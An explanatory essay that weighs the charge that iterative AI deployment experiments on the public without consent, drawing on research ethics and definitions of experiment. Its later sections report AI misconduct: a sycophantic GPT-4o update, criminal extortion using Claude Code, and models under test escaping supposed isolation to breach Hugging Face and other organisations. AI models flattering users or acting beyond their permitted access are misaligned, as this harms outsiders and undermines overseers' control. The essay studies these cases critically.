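# The objection that iterative AI deployment experiments on the public without its consent

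## Iterative deployment and the charge against it

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing a series of increasingly capable AI systems and using what the developer learns from each to make the next safer. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has defended the practice under that name for several years. It argues that nobody can work out in advance everything that people will do with a general-purpose AI system, so the developer has to release it and watch. Critics start from the same claim but argue that if a company releases a system to find out what happens, the release is an experiment on the people it affects, who never agreed to take part.

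Some of those people are users, who at least chose to open the product. Others are third parties, who face risks from a release although they neither develop nor use the system, such as someone who receives a scam email that a stranger wrote with a chatbot. In medicine, a researcher who wants to try a risky treatment on people needs their informed consent, which is voluntary agreement given after hearing and understanding the risks. Before the study starts, it must also pass ethics review by a committee independent of the researchers. AI companies do not seek such consent from third parties, and the critics ask why the two cases should differ.

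### What OpenAI wants to learn

The practice goes back at least to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. OpenAI held back the full model, citing the danger of misuse, and released a partial version first and the rest months later. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported that Miles Brundage, who was closely involved and later headed policy research at the company, regards that rollout as a forerunner of iterative deployment, with small steps and lessons shared at each one. In June 2020 OpenAI began giving developers and researchers access to its models through an API, an interface that lets outside programs use a model without holding a copy of it.

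OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes in some detail what the company learned from the first two years of deployment. Internal and outside research had led staff to prepare mainly for political disinformation and malicious code. They then detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, many of them for other purposes, such as spam promoting dubious medical products or role-play of racist fantasies. Staff had also worried about long misleading articles, so they capped the length of the text that the model could produce. A pilot study of long-form writing then showed that the caps had little effect on violations of the company's rules, and staff came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content could be the greater risk. They would probably not have found this out without customers.

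The early releases were also fairly cautious. OpenAI analysed risks beforehand, began GPT-3 as a private beta, tried out new uses with a few customers, limited how much each could generate and reviewed incidents afterwards. It dropped the API waiting list only when staff felt more confident that they could catch misuse. In the same post, the company acknowledged effects on people other than its customers. It said its models were contributing to the loss of some jobs and the creation of others, and that it did not understand the net effects well. It also said that a use that is profitable for the customer, such as fully automated copywriting, could be bad for everyone else who has to read the results.

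By 2023, learning from deployment was part of how OpenAI presented itself to lawmakers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, included a section called "Deployment Safety and Learning" in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in 2025, presents the mature version of the case. It gives three reasons for releasing systems step by step: the company learns about safety and misuse, society gets time to adapt, and people get the benefits of AI. All three reasons assume that capability grows gradually enough for the lessons of one system to help with the next.

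A release looks like an experiment only because the company aims to learn from it. A company that released a chatbot purely to sell it might be careless, but nobody would accuse it of running a study. OpenAI, however, wrote that "beyond laboratory experiments, we must test systems in the real world", which closely matches the critics' own description. The aim of giving society time to adapt assumes that a release affects people who never signed up for anything, since teachers, judges, employers and the recipients of spam all have to adapt. The public policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June groups AI literacy, workforce transition and deepfakes under resilience, and all three concern people whether or not they use the company's products.

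Only the benefits could still justify the risk. If a model's risks become unacceptable even relative to its benefits, OpenAI expects to test it in controlled settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools that the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. The company itself weighs the harm against the good. It writes that societies will have to find democratic ways of deciding such trade-offs, but it does not make any release wait for them. Altman was blunter in October 2026, when he argued that the benefits of AI justify accepting some harm, according to *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”* (Stanciuc, 2026). A critic can agree that the benefits outweigh the harm and still ask who agreed to accept that harm.

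### Who the guinea pigs are

The people who press this charge use much the same words, but they do not all have the same victims in mind.

The narrowest version of the objection concerns paying customers. Barnes (2026) made it in *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, which appeared in The New Republic two weeks after Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed a registration statement for its share offering. Customers are easiest to picture as test subjects, since a company can observe what they do with its product. But they also have the most plausible claim to have agreed to something, and they can stop using the product.

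*Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, a 2023 opinion piece in The Hill by the philosopher Moti Mizrahi, argues that AI companies should bear the burden of proof and run controlled tests on informed volunteers, as drug companies do. Altman had told a developers' conference that "gradual iterative deployment" was the best way to address the safety problems of AI, and that people should start using AI agents now to get a feel for what was coming. Mizrahi imagines a drug company, XPharma, saying the same about a drug with known safety issues. He argues that nobody would take XPharma seriously, because a drug company must show that its drug is safe and effective, through trials on volunteers who have given informed consent, before it may sell the drug to the general public.

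Mizrahi writes of "all of us", but the analogy fits users much better than it fits everyone. A drug mostly harms the person who takes it, with some exceptions such as antibiotic resistance, so a volunteer in a drug trial can consent to most of the risk. A volunteer who tests a system that writes persuasive email cannot consent for the people who will receive the email, who are not in the trial. Controlled testing might still protect recipients indirectly by catching faults early, though a system under test can also harm outsiders without being released. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models, running with reduced safeguards during internal cybersecurity tests, got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised the systems of another firm, Hugging Face.

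Mizrahi also calls iterative deployment "utterly empty as a safety measure", which goes too far. In the length caps episode, a small but real counterexample, a company corrected a mistaken safety measure because of what it saw in use. As Mizrahi points out, drug companies do something similar in trials after approval. So the complaint has to be about what the company skipped before general use, not about its learning from that use.

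Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public" and that no other industry could get away with it. Chaudhry was particularly worried that a gradual rollout may expose the world to harmful capabilities before the company has fully dealt with them. The comparison with other industries is too sweeping, because ordinary software has worked this way for decades. Two critics start from that fact, and they say explicitly that they mean everyone, not only customers.

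Linnet Taylor, a scholar of data governance, traces the problem to treating software as a "continual beta", a product that is never finished and whose maker watches its users in real time. In Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, Taylor lists populations that have already been experimented on: refugees on whom organisations tried out biometric and payment systems, families who got rent-free housing for taking part in a permanent marketing experiment, and African mobile-money customers whose providers offered them to firms with new applications to test. Those experiments were limited to particular groups, but in Taylor's view generative AI is not, because developers are building it into the base layers of other applications, where people can hardly avoid it. The harms Taylor mentions affect institutions as much as users: lawyers have filed briefs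 with invented citations, students cheat, and the public becomes less sure what counts as established fact. Taylor describes people as "the subjects of an experiment being conducted across society", which they often cannot see.

*Society is Not Software*, by Brad Littlejohn, who works on child online safety, makes a similar argument from the political right. Littlejohn argues that iterative deployment makes sense for code because code is easy to repair. If an update breaks something, the company sends out a patch. A society that has reorganised itself around a new technology is harder to restore, because people lose skills, children form habits, and the firms that profit gain the power to block new laws. He also argues that OpenAI and its rivals are wrong to call themselves labs, since the public is where the experiment happens: "we are the AI labs". The drug comparison leaves out this problem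 of repair. An experimenter can normally stop a trial, but if Littlejohn is right, the developer of a widely used AI system may learn that it was harmful too late for stopping to undo much.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a Turing Award winner, makes the widest charge. "We are all guinea pigs in an enormous experiment", he told an audience at the Technical University of Berlin on November 6, 2026, adding that about a dozen people were running it. Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* also reports that he compared AI with aviation, construction and pharmaceuticals, where companies have to demonstrate safety to independent evaluators, while AI companies do much of the evaluating themselves. The experiment he describes is the whole rapid development of AI under private control, not only iterative deployment, so a company could stop releasing products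 and still be conducting it.

These texts contain two complaints, which call for different remedies. Mizrahi, Littlejohn and Bengio all argue that a company should show that a system is safe before releasing it. Regulators could meet this demand with a licensing scheme like the one for drugs, though Littlejohn doubts that federal officials would run one well. The second complaint, which is the basis of the objection that follows, is about permission: the people at risk should have a say, or at least someone independent should decide on their behalf. Even a perfect licensing scheme would not meet this demand by itself, just as a drug's approval does not allow a doctor to give it to patients without asking them.

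### The argument in five steps

None of the critics sets the objection out premise by premise. Put together from what they write, it runs like this:

1. Releasing a system in order to learn from it is an experiment.
2. The experiment puts third parties at risk.
3. Those third parties have not consented, and no independent body has reviewed the experiment.
4. Experiments that put people at more than minimal risk need consent and review.
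5. So the practice is wrong as it stands.

The argument is about third parties because they are the hard case for the companies. Users have at least clicked to accept terms, though how much consent that shows is debatable. As written, the argument also has a gap. Premise 2 mentions risk, but premise 4 mentions more than minimal risk, so the conclusion follows only if the risk to third parties is more than minimal. That may be true of some releases, such as a system that finds security holes in other people's software, but not of others, such as one that drafts shopping lists.

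OpenAI's own publications give the opening steps a good deal of support. The company says that it tests systems in the real world in order to learn, and it has acknowledged since 2022 that its models affect people who do not use them. Premise 3 is solid on consent and weaker on review. In its 2026 governance paper, OpenAI backs independent assessments and stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment, so the idea of an outside check is no longer foreign to the industry. Such an evaluation measures what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. An ethics committee also asks whether the people bearing the risk have agreed to it and whether they are the ones who stand to gain, and a model can pass the evaluation without anyone asking those questions.

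The words "as it stands" matter too. Someone who accepts all four premises could conclude that companies should find some form of consent and review that works for a whole society, if there is one, rather than stop releasing AI systems.

### Where premise 4 comes from

The demand for consent and review came out of scandals, and Taylor's essay invokes that history directly. In 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted doctors who had experimented on prisoners in Nazi concentration camps. Their judgment set out ten conditions for permissible experiments, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first is that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential", and another gives the subject the liberty to end the experiment. The judges made the experimenter responsible for obtaining consent and did not ask for a review committee.

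Review became a general legal requirement in the United States after the Tuskegee syphilis study. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed several hundred Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, deceived them about their condition and withheld treatment even after penicillin had become standard. In 1974, Congress responded with a law that required institutions seeking federal health research money to set up review boards and created a national commission to identify the underlying principles. The commission's Belmont Report of 1979 sets out three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as capable of deciding for themselves and protecting those who are not; informed consent follows from this principle. Beneficence means avoiding harm and maximizing the balance of benefit over risk. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly, so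 that researchers do not concentrate the risks on people who are poor, captive or easy to reach.

The companies and their critics mostly don't answer each other, because they appeal to different principles. The companies argue from beneficence when they weigh AI's benefits against its harms. The critics' complaint that nobody asked the public rests on respect for persons, and the treatment of Taylor's refugees and mobile-money customers is a matter of justice. The commission did not treat a good result under one principle as a substitute for the other two.

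In 1991 fifteen federal departments and agencies adopted a shared regulation based on this thinking, the Common Rule. It requires approval by an institutional review board (IRB), a committee of at least five people that must include a member from outside the institution and a member whose main concerns are not scientific. Researchers may sit on the board but may not vote on studies in which they have a stake. The rule mainly covers research that the federal government conducts or funds, and it has its own definition of research, so premise 4 is a moral claim modeled on the law rather than a statement of what the law requires of an AI company.

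The threshold of minimal risk comes from the same regulation. A study involves minimal risk if the expected harm is no more likely and no greater than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. Researchers normally need consent even for minimal-risk studies, but a board may waive it under certain conditions, and a single experienced member can often handle the review. Premise 4 is therefore more lenient than actual practice, since it requires nothing when the risk is minimal. Oddly, the standard can also become easier to meet as a technology spreads. Once AI-written scams are common, they count among the risks of daily life, so a new system that adds a few more could look harmless.

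A larger difficulty is that the word "people" covers more than the human subjects whom the Common Rule protects. Those are roughly the living persons whom a researcher studies by intervening, interacting or gathering identifiable private information. The stranger who opens a scam email is not one of them, because OpenAI does not study that person and probably never learns that he or she exists. The Belmont commission recognized that research can endanger others, and it counted risks to subjects' families and to society at large among those a committee should weigh, but it gave the right to refuse only to subjects.

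## Whether releasing an AI system is an experiment

Premise 1 of the objection holds that releasing an AI system in order to learn from it is an experiment. This is obviously true in the everyday sense of the word, but as Hansson pointed out in *Experiments* (2015), people may also call trying a new recipe an experiment. Nobody expects a cook to get ethics approval, and premise 4, which holds that risky experiments require consent and review, draws its authority from medical research. The objection therefore works only if a release is an experiment in a more demanding sense. Lawyers and philosophers use at least three such senses, and whether an AI release qualifies depends on which one is used.

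### Research, social experiments and real-world research

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". An investigation is systematic if it follows a plan for collecting and analysing information. Its results are generalizable if they should hold for people or settings other than the ones studied. The word "designed" makes the definition depend on what the investigators intended, so a company that learns something about its customers by chance has not done research.

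The Belmont Report also distinguishes research from practice. Practice means interventions meant solely to improve the well-being of a particular patient or client, with a reasonable expectation of success. Research tests a hypothesis and permits conclusions, usually under a formal protocol. Novelty alone does not turn practice into research under the report's definitions, so a surgeon who departs from the standard operation is not necessarily running a study. But the report says that radically new procedures should become the object of formal research at an early stage, and that an activity with any element of research should go through review.

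AI releases don't fit neatly into either research or practice. A doctor may try something new without a committee's approval partly because the doctor has a duty to the patient and acts only for the patient's good. A company that launches a product also acts for its shareholders, and no one owes a doctor's duty to the people who receive scam emails written by a chatbot. Showing that a release is not research therefore does not show that it is practice in the commission's sense, or that it deserves the same trust.

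Engineers and sociologists have used a much wider idea of an experiment. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger argued in their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering* that engineering is a form of social experimentation. In the 1990s the sociologists Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer wrote of "real-world experiments", stressing that the risks of a new technology are unpredictable until people use it. *Technology in Society*, a textbook chapter, uses the Titanic to illustrate the view that engineering is "an experiment on a social scale involving human subjects". The ship had a capacity of 3,547 but needed lifeboat places for only 825, because people thought it was unsinkable, and 1,522 of the 2,227 people on board died.

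The Dutch philosopher van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental if people have too little operational experience with it to readily judge its benefits and risks from that experience. A new bridge of a known design is not experimental, whereas Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, surely was. Experience with a technology can also be uneven. After more than fifty years of nuclear power, people still know very little about storing waste that has to stay safe for up to 10,000 years.

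Van de Poel argues that introducing such a technology is a de facto social experiment, whether or not anyone means to learn from it. He wants societies to make the experiment deliberate by introducing the technology gradually, monitoring its effects and changing course, under ethical conditions adapted from medicine. Apart from those conditions, his proposal closely resembles OpenAI's case for iterative deployment.

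In a footnote to *LLMs beyond the lab*, the philosopher Mollen (2025) sets that tradition aside. He studies what he calls real-world research, such as trials of self-driving cars on public roads. His dissertation at van de Poel's university, *Prototype Ethics* (2025), gives two criteria for such research. The people who run it must explicitly intend to learn something about the intervention, and they must run it in ordinary surroundings, with less control than they would have in a laboratory. They don't need a hypothesis or a control group. A company that introduces a risky new technology with no interest in the results is therefore conducting a social experiment by van de Poel's definition, but it isn't doing research by Mollen's.

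### Three releases compared

Three cases show how the definitions apply. In the first, a company puts a new general-purpose model on sale. In the second, a company runs an A/B test, in which randomly chosen groups of users get different versions of a product and staff compare the results. In the third, a company releases a model after announcing that it wants to find out how people will misuse it.

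| | Common Rule and Belmont Report | van de Poel's social experiment | Mollen's real-world research |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model release | No | Yes, if people have little experience with such a system | Only if the company explicitly aims to learn from it |
| A/B test inside a product | Yes if the aim is knowledge that holds beyond the product; otherwise doubtful | Only if the change itself is unfamiliar | Yes |
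| Release announced as a way to learn about misuse | Arguable | Yes, on the same condition as any other release | Yes |

These definitions differ most on the A/B test. A company that compares two colours for a button is using the method of a clinical trial, but the stakes are trivial, and van de Poel would not call it a social experiment. Under the Common Rule, the answer depends on what the company wants to know. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid told badly matched pairs that they were good matches, and they sent each other more messages. OkCupid could say that it was only checking whether its own compatibility scores worked. Facebook could less easily say this about its 2012 study, which changed how many positive or negative posts some users saw to find out whether the mood of their own posts would change to match. The results were published as a finding about how emotions spread among people.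 Mollen treats both cases as clear examples of real-world research.

Unlike an A/B test, a general release has no comparison and often no research question, so it doesn't look like a study. Yet releasing a system that can act on a user's behalf across the internet may change more lives than a thousand A/B tests. By van de Poel's definition, the release is an experiment even if nobody at the company looks at the logs. Iterative deployment first looked like an experiment because the company intends to learn from it, but van de Poel's definition doesn't require that intention. He thinks it only makes the experiment more responsible.

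Premise 1 describes a release that a company announces as a way to learn about misuse, and such a release might or might not count as research under the Common Rule. OpenAI wrote up its lessons from GPT-3 in 2022 partly for other developers to use, which suggests it aimed to do more than improve one product. But US regulators have said that an intention to publish is not enough to turn a quality-improvement project into research. The systematic part of research is also mostly missing. OpenAI monitored use and reviewed incidents, as any careful firm might, but it described no plan, fixed in advance, for what it would measure and how it would draw conclusions.

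So premise 1 is true in Mollen's sense and, for unfamiliar systems, in van de Poel's, but uncertain in the legal sense. Premise 4 relies on rules that doctors and lawyers wrote for research in roughly the Belmont commission's sense. If a critic means "social experiment" in premise 1 and "research on human subjects" in premise 4, the conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true. Mollen's definition connects the two premises better, since a company that sets out to gather knowledge from people's lives is at least doing research of a kind. But he argues that review and guidelines for real-world research cannot simply copy the existing rules.

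### Whether the label matters

The philosopher Martin Peterson thinks the word "experiment" adds nothing. He opposes a proposal to stop asking whether a technology is ethically acceptable, which everyone agrees is a hard question, and to ask instead, "Is technology X an ethically acceptable social experiment?" According to the summary of *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, a chapter in Peterson's engineering-ethics textbook from Oxford University Press, the new question might be easier to answer. Peterson objects that it changes the subject. One of his examples is President Truman and the atomic bomb. Whether dropping the bomb was right depends on what it did and why it was dropped, not on whether it is called an experiment.

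Van de Poel answered in *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013) that some plainly relevant matters lie outside the traditional question, such as whether there were other ways to stop the war. His later framework suggests a fuller reply. Calling something an experiment directs attention to whether anyone is watching the effects, whether the people in charge can stop, and whether they could have tried it on a smaller scale, all of which a once-and-for-all verdict on the technology tends to skip. Peterson was not persuaded, and took the view up again in *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?*

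Peterson seems right that calling a release an experiment does not make it wrong. If a stranger uses a chatbot to cheat a pensioner out of her savings, she loses the same amount whether or not the developer was running an experiment. The intention to learn could still matter, because research ethics is strict partly to stop researchers from treating people as sources of data for somebody else's benefit. That worry applies to users, whose conversations the company studies, but it fits the pensioner poorly because the company learns nothing from her.

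Hansson reserves the word "experiment" for a procedure in which someone intervenes in the thing under study to get an outcome that is at least partly predictable. He argues that without repeatable results, there is no evidence of any regularity. A good A/B test easily meets this standard, but a general release does not, because it happens once and to everyone. In his dissertation, Mollen lists Hansson among several critics who hold that writers have used the word so broadly that it loses its analytical value.

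Hansson gives the example of Israel's transport ministry, which raised the speed limit between cities from 90 to 100 kilometres per hour in 1993, and to 110 two years later. The head of the road safety authority announced the change as an "experiment", although it had no study design, no protocol, no plan for evaluating the results and no criteria for ending it early. Physicians demanded the ethical review that a medical experiment would get, but the authorities ignored them, and road deaths rose.

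Hansson tells the story to show how loosely people use the word "experiment", but it also shows what a strict definition leaves out. The physicians had reason to complain about the same features that kept the change from being an experiment in Hansson's sense, and the ministry's carelessness did not make drivers any safer. A definition that demands good design can keep the concept precise, but anyone who uses it has to explain why a careless change should face less scrutiny than a careful experiment.

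Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, makes a different case against the word "experiment". In the natural and social sciences, the experimenter stands outside the system, sets it up, decides what goes in and can stop it. A power grid or a transport network also consists of operators, laws and customers, who reinterpret the system and change it from within, so nobody controls it from outside. An AI company is in much the same position. It can withdraw a model, but the habits that have formed around the model remain, as Littlejohn warned, and its competitors carry on regardless. Kroes concludes that introducing a technology is at most a different kind of experiment, and he urges caution about carrying over moral rules such as informed consent. But loss of control is an odd reason to relax those rules, because people have more reason to want a say beforehand if nobody can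 reliably end their exposure.

Another reply is that releasing an AI system is an experiment, but that this is not what makes it troubling. In a chapter of Mollen's dissertation, Mollen and Michael Klenk argue that real-world tests are troubling because of "coupling", not because they are research or experiments. Coupling happens when a test makes people take part in it in order to do something they could previously do without it. Before police tried out crime-prediction technology on a nightlife street in Eindhoven, people could visit the street without being part of a trial. Afterwards they had to accept both or neither. How serious this is depends on what the test ties together, so experimenting on someone's home is worse than experimenting on one street among many. Mollen counts as a subject anyone whom the research affects or observes, which is broader than the Common Rule's definition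 of a human subject and includes a person who opens a scam email. That person can no longer use email without encountering machine-written fraud.

Coupling describes the grievance of third parties better than "experiment" does, but it also applies to things that are not experiments. A new motorway couples living in a village with breathing exhaust fumes, and a chatbot would flood inboxes just the same if the company selling it had no wish to learn anything. A critic who relies on coupling has an argument about imposing risks on people who cannot avoid them, and that argument hardly depends on premise 1.

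### What deployment teaches

Whether or not releases count as experiments, companies defend them by the knowledge they yield, so they need to explain why they could not get that knowledge more safely. Mollen gives the most careful explanation, beginning with benchmarks, the standard tests that developers run on a model before release. A benchmark covers abilities that somebody thought to test for and may miss others. Good results in the laboratory may not carry over to a school or a hospital, because the tests did not reproduce the people and procedures there. Some benchmarks are presented as measures of fairness or safety without a clear definition of either. Tests of a model also cannot reveal effects such as the automation of jobs, because these are not properties of the model.

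Forecasts have other weaknesses. Researchers can ask panels of experts what a technology will do, but societies are too complicated to predict with confidence. Forecasters also tend to focus on thrilling scenarios at the expense of likely ones. Mollen gives concern about machine superintelligence as an example, though it is hard to tell in advance which scenarios are unlikely. A dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1982 underlies both weaknesses. While a technology is still easy to change, nobody knows its social effects, and by the time the effects are clear, people depend on it too heavily to change it easily.

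Mollen thinks large language models make this worse. Their size makes them opaque. OpenAI's first GPT model had about 117 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Larger models may also show abilities that smaller ones lacked. Researchers disagree about whether these abilities appear suddenly or only seem to because of how people measure them, but Mollen's argument depends only on the weaker claim that nobody knows the full range of what a model can do.

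These are good reasons to test systems outside the laboratory, but weaker reasons to release them to everybody. Most of Mollen's examples are small. New York City schools tried models for planning lessons, and the US Department of Defense compared five models on finding internal information. In a 2023 study, researchers tested phishing emails written by people, language models or both together on 112 Harvard students. The human-written emails did far better. That result is no guide to the models of 2026, but the design would still work with a new model and needs only about a hundred people. Van de Poel also favours small trials because the harm they do is smaller and easier to put right.

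Small trials can miss some kinds of misuse. OpenAI was surprised by some early misuse of its systems, such as medical spam, and explained in 2022 that it had failed to foresee some kinds and had underestimated how common others would be. A trial with volunteers would be unlikely to have revealed either, since people who sell dubious pills do not sign up as test subjects and behave as usual. A developer can learn how often strangers with their own motives will misuse a system only by letting them use it.

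Even so, OpenAI does not dwell on the limits of this evidence. It could count only the misuse it detected, and a competent influence operation is harder to spot than an advertisement for a miracle cure. The episode is therefore convincing evidence that unexpected misuse occurred, but much weaker evidence that the misuse OpenAI had expected was rare. The findings also concern a model from 2020 that produced text, so they offer little guidance on systems that can break into computer networks.

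In a later case, a release revealed a problem that better-controlled tests had missed. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people and, by the company's own description, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI concluded over the weekend that something was wrong and began restoring the old version on April 28. It explained what had happened in a May 2025 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

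The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. It launched the update because of the positive results, a decision it later called wrong.

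The A/B test was the most scientific part of the process, but it failed because staff measured whether people liked the model. People like flattery, so the harm appeared in the results as a success. Random assignment can show that a change caused a difference, but staff still have to choose which difference to measure.

Defenders of iterative deployment can fairly point out that wide use exposed within days what the tests had missed. OpenAI also reversed the change quickly, which partly answers Mollen's doubt whether developers can act on what they learn. He argues that a language model, unlike a toaster or a car, can't be straightforwardly redesigned after each bad outcome, and that monitoring may at best lead to a recall. In this case, a recall was possible and it worked. But the expert testers had already noticed something, and OpenAI later added sycophancy to its pre-launch checks, so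 it could have measured the problem beforehand. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It did learn this from deployment, but it could have done so by studying how people used the model they already had.

### What makes a release uncontrolled

Critics who call AI releases "uncontrolled" often just mean reckless. In research, "uncontrolled" has a more precise meaning, and most AI releases fit it in several ways.

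An AI release usually has no comparison group. If reports of fraud rise after a model comes out, nobody can say how much of the rise the model caused, because no similar population went without it. Comparisons can be made outside a laboratory, however. Hansson describes how Mende farmers in Sierra Leone plant two kinds of seed in adjacent rows to see which yields more, a trial they call *hungoo*. A company could do something similar by releasing a system in some regions before others, though any effects that spread over the internet would also reach the regions without it.

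Companies also seldom release a system with a written protocol that sets in advance what they will measure, for how long, and which results would count as bad. Without one, staff decide how seriously to take a warning after they have heard it, when they want to launch, as happened with the testers' unease about GPT-4o. There is normally no public stopping rule either. Many clinical trials have an independent committee that reviews interim results and can recommend ending the trial. OpenAI has published capability thresholds at which safeguards are required, but these mainly govern what must be in place before a release, and no outside body decides when harm to the public is bad enough to withdraw a product.

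Finally, the company keeps most of what it learns. OpenAI's 2022 and 2025 accounts are welcome exceptions, but OpenAI chose what to include, and outsiders cannot check the underlying data. Mollen notes that private firms increasingly hold the knowledge gained from exposing the public to AI, and that competition may make them reluctant to share it. The public then bears the risk of the research without getting most of the knowledge it produces.

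Research ethics treats these as moral faults as well as technical ones. Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues, whose work on clinical research is a standard reference, list scientific validity alongside informed consent and independent review as a requirement for every study. They reason that a study that cannot produce reliable knowledge exposes people to risk for nothing. They count a study as invalid if, for example, it is too small, relies on biased samples or neglects critical end points, meaning the outcomes that matter most. The A/B test of GPT-4o neglected a critical end point. Any release neglects the critical end point for third parties if the company records what its users do but never finds out how those actions affect other people.

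A company might answer that field research gives up control on purpose. This is partly right, because a trial that removes all the unpredictability of ordinary life cannot show how a system handles it. But a company that relaxes control over the surroundings should still write down what it is looking for. Kroes sees a deeper difficulty in projects where people keep redesigning the intervention as they go, because it is no longer clear "what is learned about what". Iterative deployment involves this kind of redesign. If misuse falls after a company has changed both its model and its filters, the cause may be the filters, the new model, or the departure of the customers who misused it most.

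Better design would fix much of this, but it would also bring a release closer to the Common Rule's definition of research. A company that writes a protocol, sets up comparison groups and publishes general findings invites demands for review, while one that releases a product and monitors it can say it is only doing business. Public opinion may also discourage formal comparisons, since some people object more to comparing two policies than to imposing either one on everybody, which psychologists call experiment aversion. If review depends on whether a release counts as research, companies that want to avoid it have a reason to learn less carefully from the risks they impose.

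## How a release harms people who never used it, and how many before anyone notices

Premise 2 of the objection, that the experiment puts third parties at risk, would matter just as much if nobody called a release an experiment. A release can harm people who have never used the product if a user turns the system against them, if the system acts on them without anyone telling it to, or if widespread use weakens something everyone relies on, such as the assumption that a photograph shows a real event.

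Arithmetic partly explains how many people a release harms before the developer steps in. The number depends heavily on the size of the release and the speed of the repair, and less than one might expect on how rare the harm is.

### Users who turn a system against others

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped a criminal who was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal personal data and demand money for keeping it private. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) says that the campaign targeted at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare, the emergency services, government and religion, and that some demands exceeded $500,000. The full account, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), says more cautiously that the campaign "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations within a month.

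The theft put many more than 17 people at risk. The criminal took thousands of individual records, including social security numbers, bank details and medical information. Claude also drew up plans for making money from the theft, and one option was to extort the people in those records. A patient of one of these healthcare providers had probably never heard of Claude Code and could not have stopped the criminal from targeting the provider.

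Criminals were extorting hospitals long before they had chatbots, so the release accounts for only part of this harm. Anthropic believes that attacks of this kind would otherwise have required a team of operators, so this criminal would probably have reached fewer organisations without the tool, though nobody can say how many fewer.

When Anthropic discovered the operation, it banned the accounts, built a new screening tool and a new detection method, and passed technical details to the authorities. This is how defenders of iterative deployment say it works. But the stronger safeguards benefit the criminal's possible future victims, while the 17 organisations were harmed before Anthropic learned what to fix.

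The same report covers other operations, including a bot for romance scams and a scheme in which North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep jobs at American companies under false identities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include surveillance, influence operations and fraud. These are only the cases that Anthropic caught, so they show that users use the product against outsiders but are weak evidence of how often this happens.

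### Systems that act on outsiders

A human criminal was behind the extortion campaign. But in 2026, several developers found that their models had got into other people's systems without anyone intending it.

The best-known victim is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI agent had gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customer or partner data. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that the intruders were its own models, which it had been testing. Privacy International's *When AI agents act outside their remit* recounts that the agents were searching for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

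OpenAI then looked for other cases, and by late September it had notified dozens of third parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), a news summary of the company's findings. It had also found 53 instances in which its agents had posted user-supplied images to image-hosting sites at unlisted links. Anyone other than the user who appeared in those images may never have dealt with OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the Hugging Face intrusion as the most severe activity of this kind that the company has found so far.

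The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. At one of them, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another incident, 15 outside systems ran a malicious file that a model had put online, including one belonging to a security company that the model had not been targeting. Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in an assessment published in September.

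All of these incidents happened while the developers were training or testing their models. This complicates the demand by Mizrahi and others that companies test their systems properly before release. Anthropic ran those evaluations to decide how to release its models safely, and the tests themselves reached outsiders. Withholding a release therefore does not by itself protect third parties. Government testing has the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet while the institute was testing it.

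In one respect, a test of this kind is more dangerous to outsiders than ordinary use. Anthropic ran the models without the cybersecurity safeguards that come with its products, to find out what the models could do without them. Staff later found that the safeguards on one released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents the company had studied in depth.

None of this is much of an argument for releasing systems early. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet, as staff had thought they were. A company that tested its models in proper isolation and never released them would spare third parties harm from both testing and release. The incidents are also weak evidence of how often a released system does the same thing. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the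 model to carry out a cyberattack. But a critic who thinks third parties should have a say before a release has the same reason to want one before a test whose isolation might fail.

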